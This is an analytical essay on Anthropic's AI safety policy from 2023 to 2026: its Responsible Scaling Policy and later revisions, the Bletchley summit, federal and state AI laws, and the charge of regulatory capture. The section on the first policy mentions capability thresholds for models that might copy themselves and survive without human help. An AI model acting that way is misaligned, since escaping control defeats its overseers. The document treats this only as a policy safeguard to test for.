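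Nate Soares and Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute were harsher in MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023). Soares put Anthropic slightly ahead of OpenAI but would have given every company an F, while Gray thought Anthropic and OpenAI were about equal. Gray found Anthropic's answer on security "aspirational", because it mostly described the company's advocacy of better security, whereas Amazon and Google could describe defences they had built over many years. He also doubted that anyone could learn much from written answers without looking at the companies' records. The same doubt applies to the 82 per cent, which measures how well Anthropic's documents matched the guide.

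### How the first RSP worked

Version 1.0 of the RSP covered only catastrophes, which Anthropic defined as events that an AI model directly caused, that would not have happened without it, and that led to something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous organisms.

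| Level | What the model can do | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Nothing that could lead to catastrophe. Examples are a chess program or a language model from 2018. | No special measures |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, but is too unreliable to be useful or adds little to a search engine. Anthropic put Claude 2 here. | Protect the weights from opportunistic thieves, publish a report on each significant model, train it to refuse harmful requests, and test for signs of ASL-3 |
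| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse, or shows early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help | Make theft of the weights unlikely for criminals and expensive for states, and release the model only if expert red-teamers fail to get seriously dangerous help from it |
| ASL-4 and above | Not yet defined | Define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model |

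Either ability was enough to put a model in ASL-3. For misuse, Anthropic would compare what people could do with the model to what they could already do with search engines and textbooks. For self-copying, the threshold was a 50 per cent success rate on a set of practical tasks. A model also counted if it could reach either threshold after extra training that cost less than 1 per cent of the original training. Anthropic included this rule because a thief could cheaply train away a model's refusals, so the tests had to measure what the model could do without them.

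Anthropic would run the tests every three months, and also whenever a model's "effective compute", which counts better training methods as extra computation, had grown fourfold. The company wanted its tests to give a warning well before the real danger, with a sixfold margin in effective compute. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 units, so the warning comes at 100. A model tested at 99 units narrowly misses the warning, and Anthropic continues training. The next test, at 396 units, sets off the warning about a third below the danger point. The margin is reliable only if Anthropic knows roughly where the danger begins, and the company admitted that no test could put a firm upper limit on a model's abilities.

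What happened after a warning depended on whether the next level's safeguards were ready:

1. If the security measures for the next level were in place, Anthropic would activate them and continue training.
2. If they were not, it would pause training and study the model.
3. If it decided that the test had been too sensitive, it would write a better one, update the policy and resume.
4. If the model really was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place.
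5. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights, and senior executives would consider deleting them.

Anthropic told the British government that this conditional pause was perhaps the policy's most notable feature. The company promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. It also wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not justify dangerous models of its own. The one exception it stated was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

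Anthropic's own staff designed the tests and interpreted the results, and its board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a panel of outsiders with no financial stake in the company. Soares also objected that even the most careful companies went ahead by default and gave only vague conditions for stopping. He thought developers should go no further without a strong reason. Soares wanted an indefinite halt to work on smarter-than-human AI, so no scaling policy would have satisfied him. But his charge of vagueness was fair for ASL-4 and above, where a pause would matter most.

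### Amodei's remarks on 1 November

Amodei explained the policy on the summit's first day. He said it was easy to predict that models would improve, because the computation available for AI was growing eightfold each year, but very hard to predict when they would acquire a particular skill. He asked his audience to imagine that each new model of car had some chance of suddenly developing a dangerous power, such as a rocket boost. A company in that position needs to test often and decide beforehand how it will respond to the results.

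Amodei also said that he had spent between 10 and 20 per cent of his time on the policy for three months and had written several drafts from scratch, and that one of his co-founders had spent half their time on it. Several teams had to hire much faster to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3. He said that a released ASL-3 model must never give out information that increased the danger of weapons, even to world experts trying to extract it, and that this would take research breakthroughs.

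Amodei then told the governments that scaling policies were "not intended as a substitute for regulation, but rather a prototype for it". He did not want them to copy Anthropic's policy into law, because it was a first attempt and almost certainly flawed in many ways. He hoped they would turn the best parts of different companies' policies into testing and auditing regimes with proper oversight.

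This was consistent with his July request to the Senate for compulsory tests, but less urgent. He had then wanted Congress to act quickly, while at Bletchley he described a process in which companies experimented first, though he wanted governments to work in parallel. The companies' part of the plan went fairly well. By December 2025 twelve companies had published frontier safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

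### What the summit produced

On the first day, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), giving Sunak the international statement he had wanted. They recognised that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or accidental. They said that developers of unusually powerful systems had a particularly strong responsibility for safety, and encouraged them to be open about how they measured and reduced the dangers. No company signed the declaration, and it set no rules for companies.

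The second result came from the smaller session on 2 November. Ten countries, not including China, and the EU took part with the companies in the last row of the guest table. Their statement, *Safety Testing* (UK government, 2023), says that models should be tested for dangers to national security and society before and after release. The governments planned to build their own capacity to test models and to share results. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind, and wanted it ready to test the models of 2024.

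The UK government later described this agreement in much stronger terms than the statement from the session did. In the chair's summary of the summit, it wrote that countries and companies had agreed to "state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release. A week later, in *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (UK Parliament, 2023), ministers told Parliament that companies had agreed to support independent testing of their next models and had committed to work with the new institute. In the session statement, participants "recognised the importance" of working together and expressed a "shared ambition" to carry out what they had discussed. The statement does not specify which models a company must submit, how long before release, or what happens if a model does badly. On the day, UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) reported that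 it was unclear whether the agreement was binding.

At most, the companies had made a political promise to let governments test their models. This still went further than the White House commitments, which let the companies choose their own testers.

The third result was a report on the state of the science. The British government commissioned it from Yoshua Bengio, who had testified beside Amodei in July, and a panel with members from the participating countries would advise him. The report would give governments a shared account of what frontier models could do and what risks they posed, but it would place no demands on companies.

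None of the three results therefore legally bound Anthropic. Its most specific promise at Bletchley was its existing commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, and only Anthropic could enforce it.

### The RSP from 2024 to 2026

Anthropic began to loosen the policy's details within about a year. Version 2.0, in October 2024, extended the testing interval from three months to six because frequent tests had left staff too little time to do them well. The company also dropped the fixed sixfold margin, saying the science of testing could not yet support it. Models that could act autonomously at the level described in the original policy no longer triggered ASL-3 automatically, but Anthropic added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

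In 2025 Anthropic relaxed two of the policy's requirements, for plausible reasons but shortly before it would have had to meet them. On 31 March it withdrew its promise to define each safety level before building models at the level below, on the grounds that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups. On 14 May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state. It argued that the relevant danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than theft to cause this. The policy's first real test came on 22 May, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model under ASL-3 safeguards.

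Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described its central promise, a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. On 24 February 2026, Version 3.0 replaced this commitment with two lists. The first covers what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do. The second covers what the whole industry should do to keep the risk low, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to doing alone.

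Under the current version (3.4) of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic promises to delay a model because of catastrophic risk in only two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk. It will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

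Neither promise applies when several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which is the case that people who worry about a race fear most. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause in cases the promises don't cover, but it has not promised one.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but slower studies did not clearly show that the risk was high. These results were too weak to persuade other companies and governments to act. Second, American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and federal action on safety had barely begun. Third, one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements on its own. The research organisation RAND had concluded that stopping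 the most capable states from stealing model weights was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

These reasons rested on an argument about competition. Anthropic wrote that if a careful company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful company can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened.

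Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, described the earlier pledge as the core of Anthropic's safety effort. She understood it to mean that the company would stop building models if they became too capable for it to control. If she is right, Anthropic gave up the most important part of the policy. The new version also conflicts with the company's 2023 statement that other developers' dangerous models were no excuse. Critics of Anthropic's founding strategy warned that year that competition would weaken its good intentions, and this is the clearest case they can point to.

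Anthropic's argument has some merit, because a pause by one of several evenly matched companies might delay dangerous AI very little. But that was just as true in September 2023, when OpenAI had the stronger model and Google had far more money. The difference was that in 2023 Anthropic still hoped governments would see the danger and coordinate the response by the time its models reached the higher levels. When they did not, Anthropic changed its promise before it had to choose between keeping it and falling behind.

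Anthropic did add a duty to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It must also admit when it thinks the absolute risk is significant, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. If it relies heavily on that comparison to justify going ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. An outside reviewer must examine the report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Outsiders should learn more about the dangers than they did under the 2023 policy, but they have less assurance about what Anthropic will do in response.

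Much now depends on the definition of "highly capable", which Anthropic revised again in version 3.4, on 8 July 2026. A model qualifies if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI doubles the pace of progress. In Anthropic's example, computation and training methods each normally improve threefold in a year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the pace would mean two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold gain. The July revision makes clear that the second condition is not met if AI does a great deal of the research but other sources of progress slow down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. AI could therefore take over much of the company's research without triggering either promise to delay. Anthropic explained that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, which it has found difficult to define.

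## Which of Anthropic's proposals became policy, and the charge of regulatory capture

Anthropic put most of its 2023 requests to the US government in public documents that any company could have written. It made the first on 20 April, two weeks before the White House meeting, asking Congress for more money for NIST, the federal measurement agency. In June it answered a consultation by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, on how to hold AI developers to account. In his July testimony, Amodei asked for compulsory safety tests and security standards. At the end of the year he and Kaplan offered scaling policies as a prototype for regulation.

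### What Anthropic asked for and what it got

| Request in 2023 | Closest government act | How near it came | Who else had asked | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 million more for NIST's AI work (April) | Up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, in the 2024 budget | Near in amount, but for a new body | NIST itself, repeatedly | Partly granted |
| A confidential register of large training runs (June) | Reports under Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Close | OpenAI and Microsoft had asked for licences, a stronger measure | Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
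| Compulsory disclosure of test methods and results (June) | California and New York laws of 2025 | Close, for the largest developers | Many researchers and advocacy groups | In force in California, due in New York in January 2027 |
| Outside red-teaming (June) and safety tests (July) as conditions of release | The White House's voluntary review framework of August 2026 | Distant, because no law requires it | Blumenthal, Bengio and Russell wanted a regulator | Three federal bills, none passed |
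| Compulsory security standards for frontier developers (July) | Duties to report or describe the protection of model weights | Partial, with no minimum standard | Security specialists | Disclosure only |
| Rules that build on scaling policies (November and December) | Seoul commitments of 2024, then the two state laws | Close on publishing a policy, distant on stopping work | ARC Evals and the British government | Voluntary worldwide, partly law in some states |
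| Guidance on how rivals may cooperate on safety under antitrust law (June) | None | None | Unclear | Failed |

Anthropic did best on disclosure and worst on anything that would let a government stop a release.

Anthropic's request for $15 million in NIST funding was its most modest proposal. *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (Anthropic, 2023) argued that officials cannot regulate what they cannot measure, and called the idea "shovel ready". NIST had already asked for $5 million of that amount. Jack Clark described the proposal as "a thing we could do today that doesn't require anything too wild" in VentureBeat's *As AI risk grows, Anthropic calls for NIST funding boost*. NIST had sought large increases in 2021, 2022 and 2023 but received far less, according to AI Business' *Google-backed Anthropic Calls for More Public Funding for AI Standards*.

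In March 2024 Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on the new AI Safety Institute, but cut the agency's total budget by about a tenth. By then the campaign for more money had many supporters. *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025), a memo from the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, refers to a joint appeal by technology organisations asking Congress to fund NIST's request.

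The June submission, which Anthropic summarised in *Charting a path to AI accountability*, was more ambitious. The company wanted governments to fund tests for dangerous abilities such as deception and autonomy, then set a risk threshold. A developer whose model exceeded the threshold without adequate safeguards would have to halt deployment and tell regulators. Anthropic also wanted outside red-teaming to become compulsory before release, but only once there were enough good outside testers.

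Anthropic asked for antitrust guidance because it feared that competition law might stop rival companies from working together on safety. The request failed, though the companies still founded the Frontier Model Forum the month after Anthropic made it. In December 2024 the federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, so companies had less guidance than when Anthropic asked.

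Anthropic raised testing again in March 2025, when the Trump administration asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan. According to Peter Wildeford's summary, *Anthropic's submission to the White House's RFI on AI policy* (2025), Anthropic asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute and require pre-deployment testing once models reached ASL-3. Anthropic released its first model with ASL-3 safeguards eleven weeks later, and no law required the government to test it. The administration kept the institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

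When the Action Plan came out in July 2025, Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected the company's submission. The plan's text supports that claim, but the recommendations Anthropic singled out, faster building of AI infrastructure and more use of AI by federal agencies, were ones its competitors also wanted. Anthropic acknowledged that the plan still lacked the disclosure standards the company had been asking for.

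### Executive Order 14110 and its threshold

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to make developers of very large models report to the Commerce Department. Developers had to describe their current and planned training, who owned the model weights, how they protected the weights, and how the model had performed in safety tests. The requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

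Anthropic's proposed register was similar. Developers would tell their national government about a model's design, computing equipment, completion date and safety plans before starting a large training run. Both schemes covered planned training as well as finished models, and both depended on the scale of training. But Anthropic's published recommendations did not give a numerical threshold, and officials have not said publicly that they took the idea from Anthropic.

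Other companies had proposed stronger rules. In May 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI asked a Senate subcommittee for an agency that would license models above a certain level of ability, and Microsoft called for licensing later that month. The NTIA consultation alone drew more than 1,400 comments. A reporting duty was a natural compromise between licences and the voluntary commitments, and officials could have reached it without reading Anthropic's submission.

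By Epoch AI's estimates, 10^26 operations was about five times the computation used to train GPT-4 and 25 times that used to train Claude 2, so no model on the market at the time exceeded the threshold. The order also did not require developers to run any particular test or to withhold a model that failed one. Commerce surveyed some developers in 2024 and proposed requiring quarterly reports that September, but it never issued a final rule. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

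The threshold would have missed much of the frontier by 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 training operations. These included models that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes Kaplan's post as saying that many had used "considerably less", and reports a clarification by Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, that the figure includes the later stages of training.

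Better training methods explain most of this. Amodei had told the Senate that training efficiency was doubling every year. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 operations in the autumn of 2023 would need an eighth of that, or 1.25 × 10^25, three years later. Officials would have had to halve the threshold every year to keep covering models of the same ability, but the executive order set a fixed number.

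This still matters because California's 2025 law uses the same threshold. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were probably not subject to the law's requirements for individual models, such as publishing a report at release, though Anthropic publishes such reports anyway. The company itself is covered if it has trained one model above the threshold, and Kaplan's use of "most" implies that it has.

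McCandlish drew the same lesson in 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He said that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss capable models, and that Anthropic had been proposing 10^25 for large developers since June. He expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because he thought it trained models more efficiently and so had more of them between the two thresholds. Nobody can check this comparison, because Anthropic doesn't have its competitors' figures. But Anthropic's disclosure that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOPs weakens the case for a compute threshold that had exempted many of them.

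### The scaling policy in Seoul, California and New York

The idea behind the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) outlasted the order. In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, which the British and South Korean governments held as a successor to Bletchley. Each company promised to publish a plan by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The plan had to state the thresholds at which the company would consider risks intolerable, how it would stay below them, and what it would do if it could not. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

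The plans companies promised at Seoul are close to the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that Anthropic released in September 2023. In a statement after the Paris summit, Anthropic called the RSP the first policy of its kind and its own version of the Seoul plans. It also asked governments to enforce openness about such plans, since no signatory faced a penalty for breaking its promise.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The law's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for dealing with catastrophic risk, and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They may not retaliate against employees who warn of catastrophic danger. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar but gives developers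 72 hours to report an incident.

| | Anthropic's RSP, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides how much danger is too much | The company | The company | The company |
| Must the company publish its plan? | It chose to | Yes | Yes |
| What happens if safeguards fall short | Training pauses | No development or deployment | Whatever the company's plan provides |
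| Who enforces it | Anthropic's board | Nobody | California's attorney general, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |

When the idea moved from company policy into law, it became enforceable but no longer included the promise to stop. The New York legislature had passed a version of RAISE that barred developers from releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the act closer to California's.

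SB 53 also lets a developer weaken its framework, provided it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Less than eight weeks later Anthropic replaced the central promise of its RSP, and California had no power to object. State officials are still working out how to apply the law, and Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that their choices will matter for AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

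### How much of this was Anthropic's doing

A company that asks for a policy and later gets it has not necessarily caused it. Good evidence of influence would be an official's account or a government record that traces a provision to Anthropic. Distinctive wording that appeared first in Anthropic's documents would also help, especially if nobody else was asking for the same thing. So would checking whether governments reached the same result where Anthropic was less involved.

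These tests give little reason to credit Anthropic with the executive order's reporting duty. No official has credited the company with it, the wording is not distinctive, and other companies had asked for more. The European Union also adopted a similar rule through legislation it had begun in 2021. Its AI Act, agreed in December 2023, presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose a systemic risk, and requires their developers to test them and report serious incidents. The White House meetings and the Senate forums had no formal part in that law.

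The evidence that Anthropic influenced policy is stronger for the RSP. Anthropic published its policy before any other company, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. The Seoul text shares its basic structure of thresholds, safeguards and a promise to stop. But Anthropic had taken the idea from ARC Evals, and the British government was promoting it at the same time. Anthropic's example probably made the idea look practical and led other companies to publish their policies sooner. Without Anthropic, ARC Evals and the British government would probably have persuaded another company to go first.

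The best evidence of direct influence concerns a detail of SB 53, a California law passed two years after the 2023 meetings. *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025) says that the company proposed an early version of the law's exemption for smaller developers. Anthropic's public proposal of July 2025 suggested exempting companies below about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research spending. The legislature set the revenue threshold five times higher.

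Newsom had also asked three experts for advice after he vetoed an earlier bill, and SB 53 drew on their June 2025 report. One of them, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since agreed to join Anthropic as its chief global affairs officer. The later job offer is not evidence that Anthropic shaped the report, though critics may find it uncomfortable.

None of this evidence isolates the effect of attending the 2023 meetings. Anthropic could have sent its memo to Congress, answered the NTIA and published the RSP even if it had not been invited to any of them. The meetings may have made officials read those documents more carefully, but nobody involved has said so.

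### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated company shapes rules to serve itself rather than the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this was the normal result of regulation, because an industry cares more about its own rules than anyone else does. A company can be sincere and still benefit. In a well-known version of the theory, Baptists and bootleggers both support a ban on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because it removes their competition.

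The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied this story to AI in a June 2023 essay. He argued that chief executives who asked for regulation would make more money if the government protected a small cartel of approved AI companies from start-ups and open-source competitors. In October 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups and Meta published its model weights, so both men also had commercial reasons for their views.

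Open-source developers make the most specific version of this complaint. In July 2023 Amodei asked Congress for strict security standards, but a developer cannot both guard a model's weights and let everyone download them. If Congress had applied such a standard to every powerful model, it would have outlawed the open releases of some of Anthropic's competitors. Little would have changed for Anthropic, which sells access to its models and keeps their weights secret.

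The AI Now Institute was also critical, but it wanted more regulation of the large companies. In an April 2023 report it warned that a policy centred on audits and technical evaluation could strengthen the industry's position and distract from structural remedies, such as limits on companies' market power and their use of data. Anthropic's requests fit this description, because it wanted the government to fund better measurements, and in 2023 most of the people who knew how to make them worked at companies like Anthropic. A regulator that depends on a company's tests, experts and definitions of danger may come to share the company's priorities, even without bribery or bad faith.

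David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI, made the best-known accusation on 14 October 2025. In a reply to Clark on X, he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas.

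Sacks exaggerated Anthropic's part in state legislation. State lawmakers introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2025, many on subjects such as faked images and hiring, and Anthropic had little to do with most of the bills. He was right that fear is central to Anthropic's case for regulation, but that does not show that the fear is unfounded or that the company benefits from the rules.

### Anthropic's replies and who pays

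Amodei answered Sacks a week later. He pointed to SB 53's exemption for smaller companies and said that damaging start-ups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them are Anthropic's customers. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman also took Anthropic's side, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025).

Amodei's point about customers is weaker than he suggested, because most start-ups that buy Claude build products on it and do not train frontier models. Andreessen and Sacks were worried about the few that might compete with Anthropic, and a company can value its customers and still want fewer competitors.

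The exemption is a much better answer to the charge of regulatory capture. Anthropic's revenue in 2023 was far below $500 million, so the main duties of a law like SB 53 would not have applied to it when it first went to the White House. By October 2025 its revenue was running at $7 billion a year, and it was clearly covered, along with Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The law therefore puts its costs on Anthropic and on companies that are mostly richer.

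Those costs are small. The maximum fine for one violation is about 0.014 per cent of $7 billion. Anthropic was publishing most of what the law requires before it passed, so the company gave up little by supporting the bill. A large competitor with no safety framework would have had more work to do, but could easily have afforded it.

Computing power is a far bigger obstacle to a new competitor than any of these laws. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026, for Epoch AI) puts the company's spending on computing at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Compared with that spending, the cost of writing a safety framework and reporting incidents would hardly affect a start-up's decision to enter the market, even without the exemption.

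Open models have also remained legal. Biden's executive order only asked for a study of open weights, and the resulting NTIA report of July 2024 recommended monitoring rather than restrictions. SB 53 requires companies to describe how they secure unreleased weights but leaves them free to publish a model. Open-source developers were right that Anthropic's 2023 requests could hurt them, but lawmakers did not act on the part that would have done so.

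Sacks has a better case against the lower threshold that Anthropic now wants. In October 2026 he wrote that some ideas in a federal bill drafted by Anthropic could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that a threshold of 10^25 operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he added that the cost could give better-funded laboratories an advantage. He put the leading models at roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

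Four days later, Kaplan's disclosure showed that this comparison was out of date for Anthropic, since most of its 2026 models were below 10^26. Sacks is still right that 10^25 operations is within a start-up's reach. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 training operations a second in practice, so reaching the threshold would take about 7 million chip-hours, which costs around $14 million at $2 an hour. A threshold based on computation alone would therefore cover some small companies. McCandlish said Anthropic's proposal was for large developers, and if the final text keeps a size test as firm as California's, most of Sacks's objection will no longer apply.

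### Anthropic's record on particular bills

Anthropic's conduct on SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, supports both sides of the argument. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down. In July, Anthropic asked legislators to remove the state's power to sue before a catastrophe happened and to drop a planned new agency. Legislators made many of the changes Anthropic wanted. In August, Amodei told Governor Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it in September.

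Critics can fairly say that Anthropic helped weaken the strictest AI safety bill to get so far in an American state. But a company that wanted heavy rules to keep out competitors would have supported the original version. Anthropic acted more like one that accepted some regulation and wanted to limit the state's power over it.

In 2025 Anthropic opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill, and endorsed SB 53 before the legislature's final vote. It was less supportive of New York's RAISE Act. Clark complained in June 2025 that the bill was too broad and that its fines could endanger smaller companies, and Anthropic supported it only around the time it became law. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by Amodei, lists RAISE among the laws Anthropic helped to pass, along with SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315, but Clark's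 criticism and the company's late support complicate that account of RAISE.

In the essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had concentrated on disclosure because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed rules could easily have missed them while creating useless paperwork. That is reasonable, but it leaves out that Anthropic asked for compulsory tests in the summer of 2023. The company retreated to disclosure when it could not get them, and returned to asking for binding rules in 2026.

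Amodei now wanted regulation modelled on that of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Outside evaluators would have to test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The evaluators could be private, but the government would authorise and inspect them. If Congress passed such a law, the government could block any model that posed an unacceptable risk, including Anthropic's most profitable product on the day of its release.

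Anthropic then drafted a weaker bill for Congress, and Politico published a leaked copy on 16 October 2026. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes its terms. The government could block a model only if it might cause at least $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, through a cyberattack, a biological weapon or loss of control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, and no other agency could suspend the model. Developers could pay their own evaluators, provided this did not affect the evaluators' independence.

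*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) identified several further problems. Evaluators could certify themselves, although in June Amodei had wanted the government to authorise them. The judge would have to consider the harm a block might do to the developer, its users and the public, but the bill did not mention the harm of releasing the model. The Commerce Department could not set standards for evaluators or define what made a model safe. The bill would also override state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 and RAISE, and prevent states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim thought the bill might make dangerous models harder to stop than they already were, though he praised its provisions on security and automated research.

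Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that congressional offices had asked to see the June proposals as a bill, and that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the reply and considers it inadequate, arguing that a company that circulates a bill shows what it would settle for. Cimino also said that the language overriding state laws was not precise enough. Anthropic promised to revise it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

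The draft is the best evidence for the charge of capture, but it points to a different motive from the one Sacks alleged. He accused Anthropic of using strict rules to burden smaller companies, whereas the most questionable parts of the draft would have protected Anthropic, OpenAI and Google from the government. Hashim suggested that Anthropic feared arbitrary treatment because the administration had already targeted it. That makes the safeguards for developers easier to understand, but doesn't explain why evaluators should certify themselves.

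Congress was moving away from the draft by December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious federal bills: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release, which goes beyond what Amodei asked for in 2023.

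Amodei had appealed to Congress again a few days earlier, and his proposals got a chilly reception outside the company, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won large majorities in both chambers in November and appear eager to investigate technology companies. If Anthropic had captured federal policy on frontier models, the bills before Congress would probably look more like its own proposals.

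### Whether the meetings helped Anthropic raise money

Anthropic announced its $450 million funding round on 23 May 2023, nineteen days after the White House meeting. The press had reported in March that Spark Capital was preparing to lead the round, and Google had already invested by the time of the meeting, so the timing is weak evidence of a connection.

The larger deals came in the autumn. On 25 September, twelve days after the first Senate forum, Amazon said it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic. In late October, days before Bletchley, the press reported that Google would invest up to $2 billion more. Both companies had strong commercial reasons to invest, since they sold cloud computing and Anthropic needed enormous amounts of it. Amazon also had no model of its own to match GPT-4.

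The most direct evidence of a benefit is in the announcement of the Amazon deal, which mentioned that both companies had joined Biden at the White House in July to support the voluntary commitments. The companies evidently thought the association would reassure customers or investors. This shows that they used the meeting as publicity, but not that Amazon invested more because of it.

Anthropic's invitations may still have helped it in ways that left no record. A bank or hospital choosing an AI supplier in 2023 might have trusted a little-known company more after seeing its chief executive beside the heads of Google and Microsoft. Testing this would require customers' or investors' own accounts of their decisions, or a comparison with a similar company that was left out. The closest candidate is Inflection, which missed the May meeting and joined the commitments in July. It raised $1.3 billion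 in June 2023, so investors were evidently willing to put large sums into a frontier start-up that had not been to the White House.

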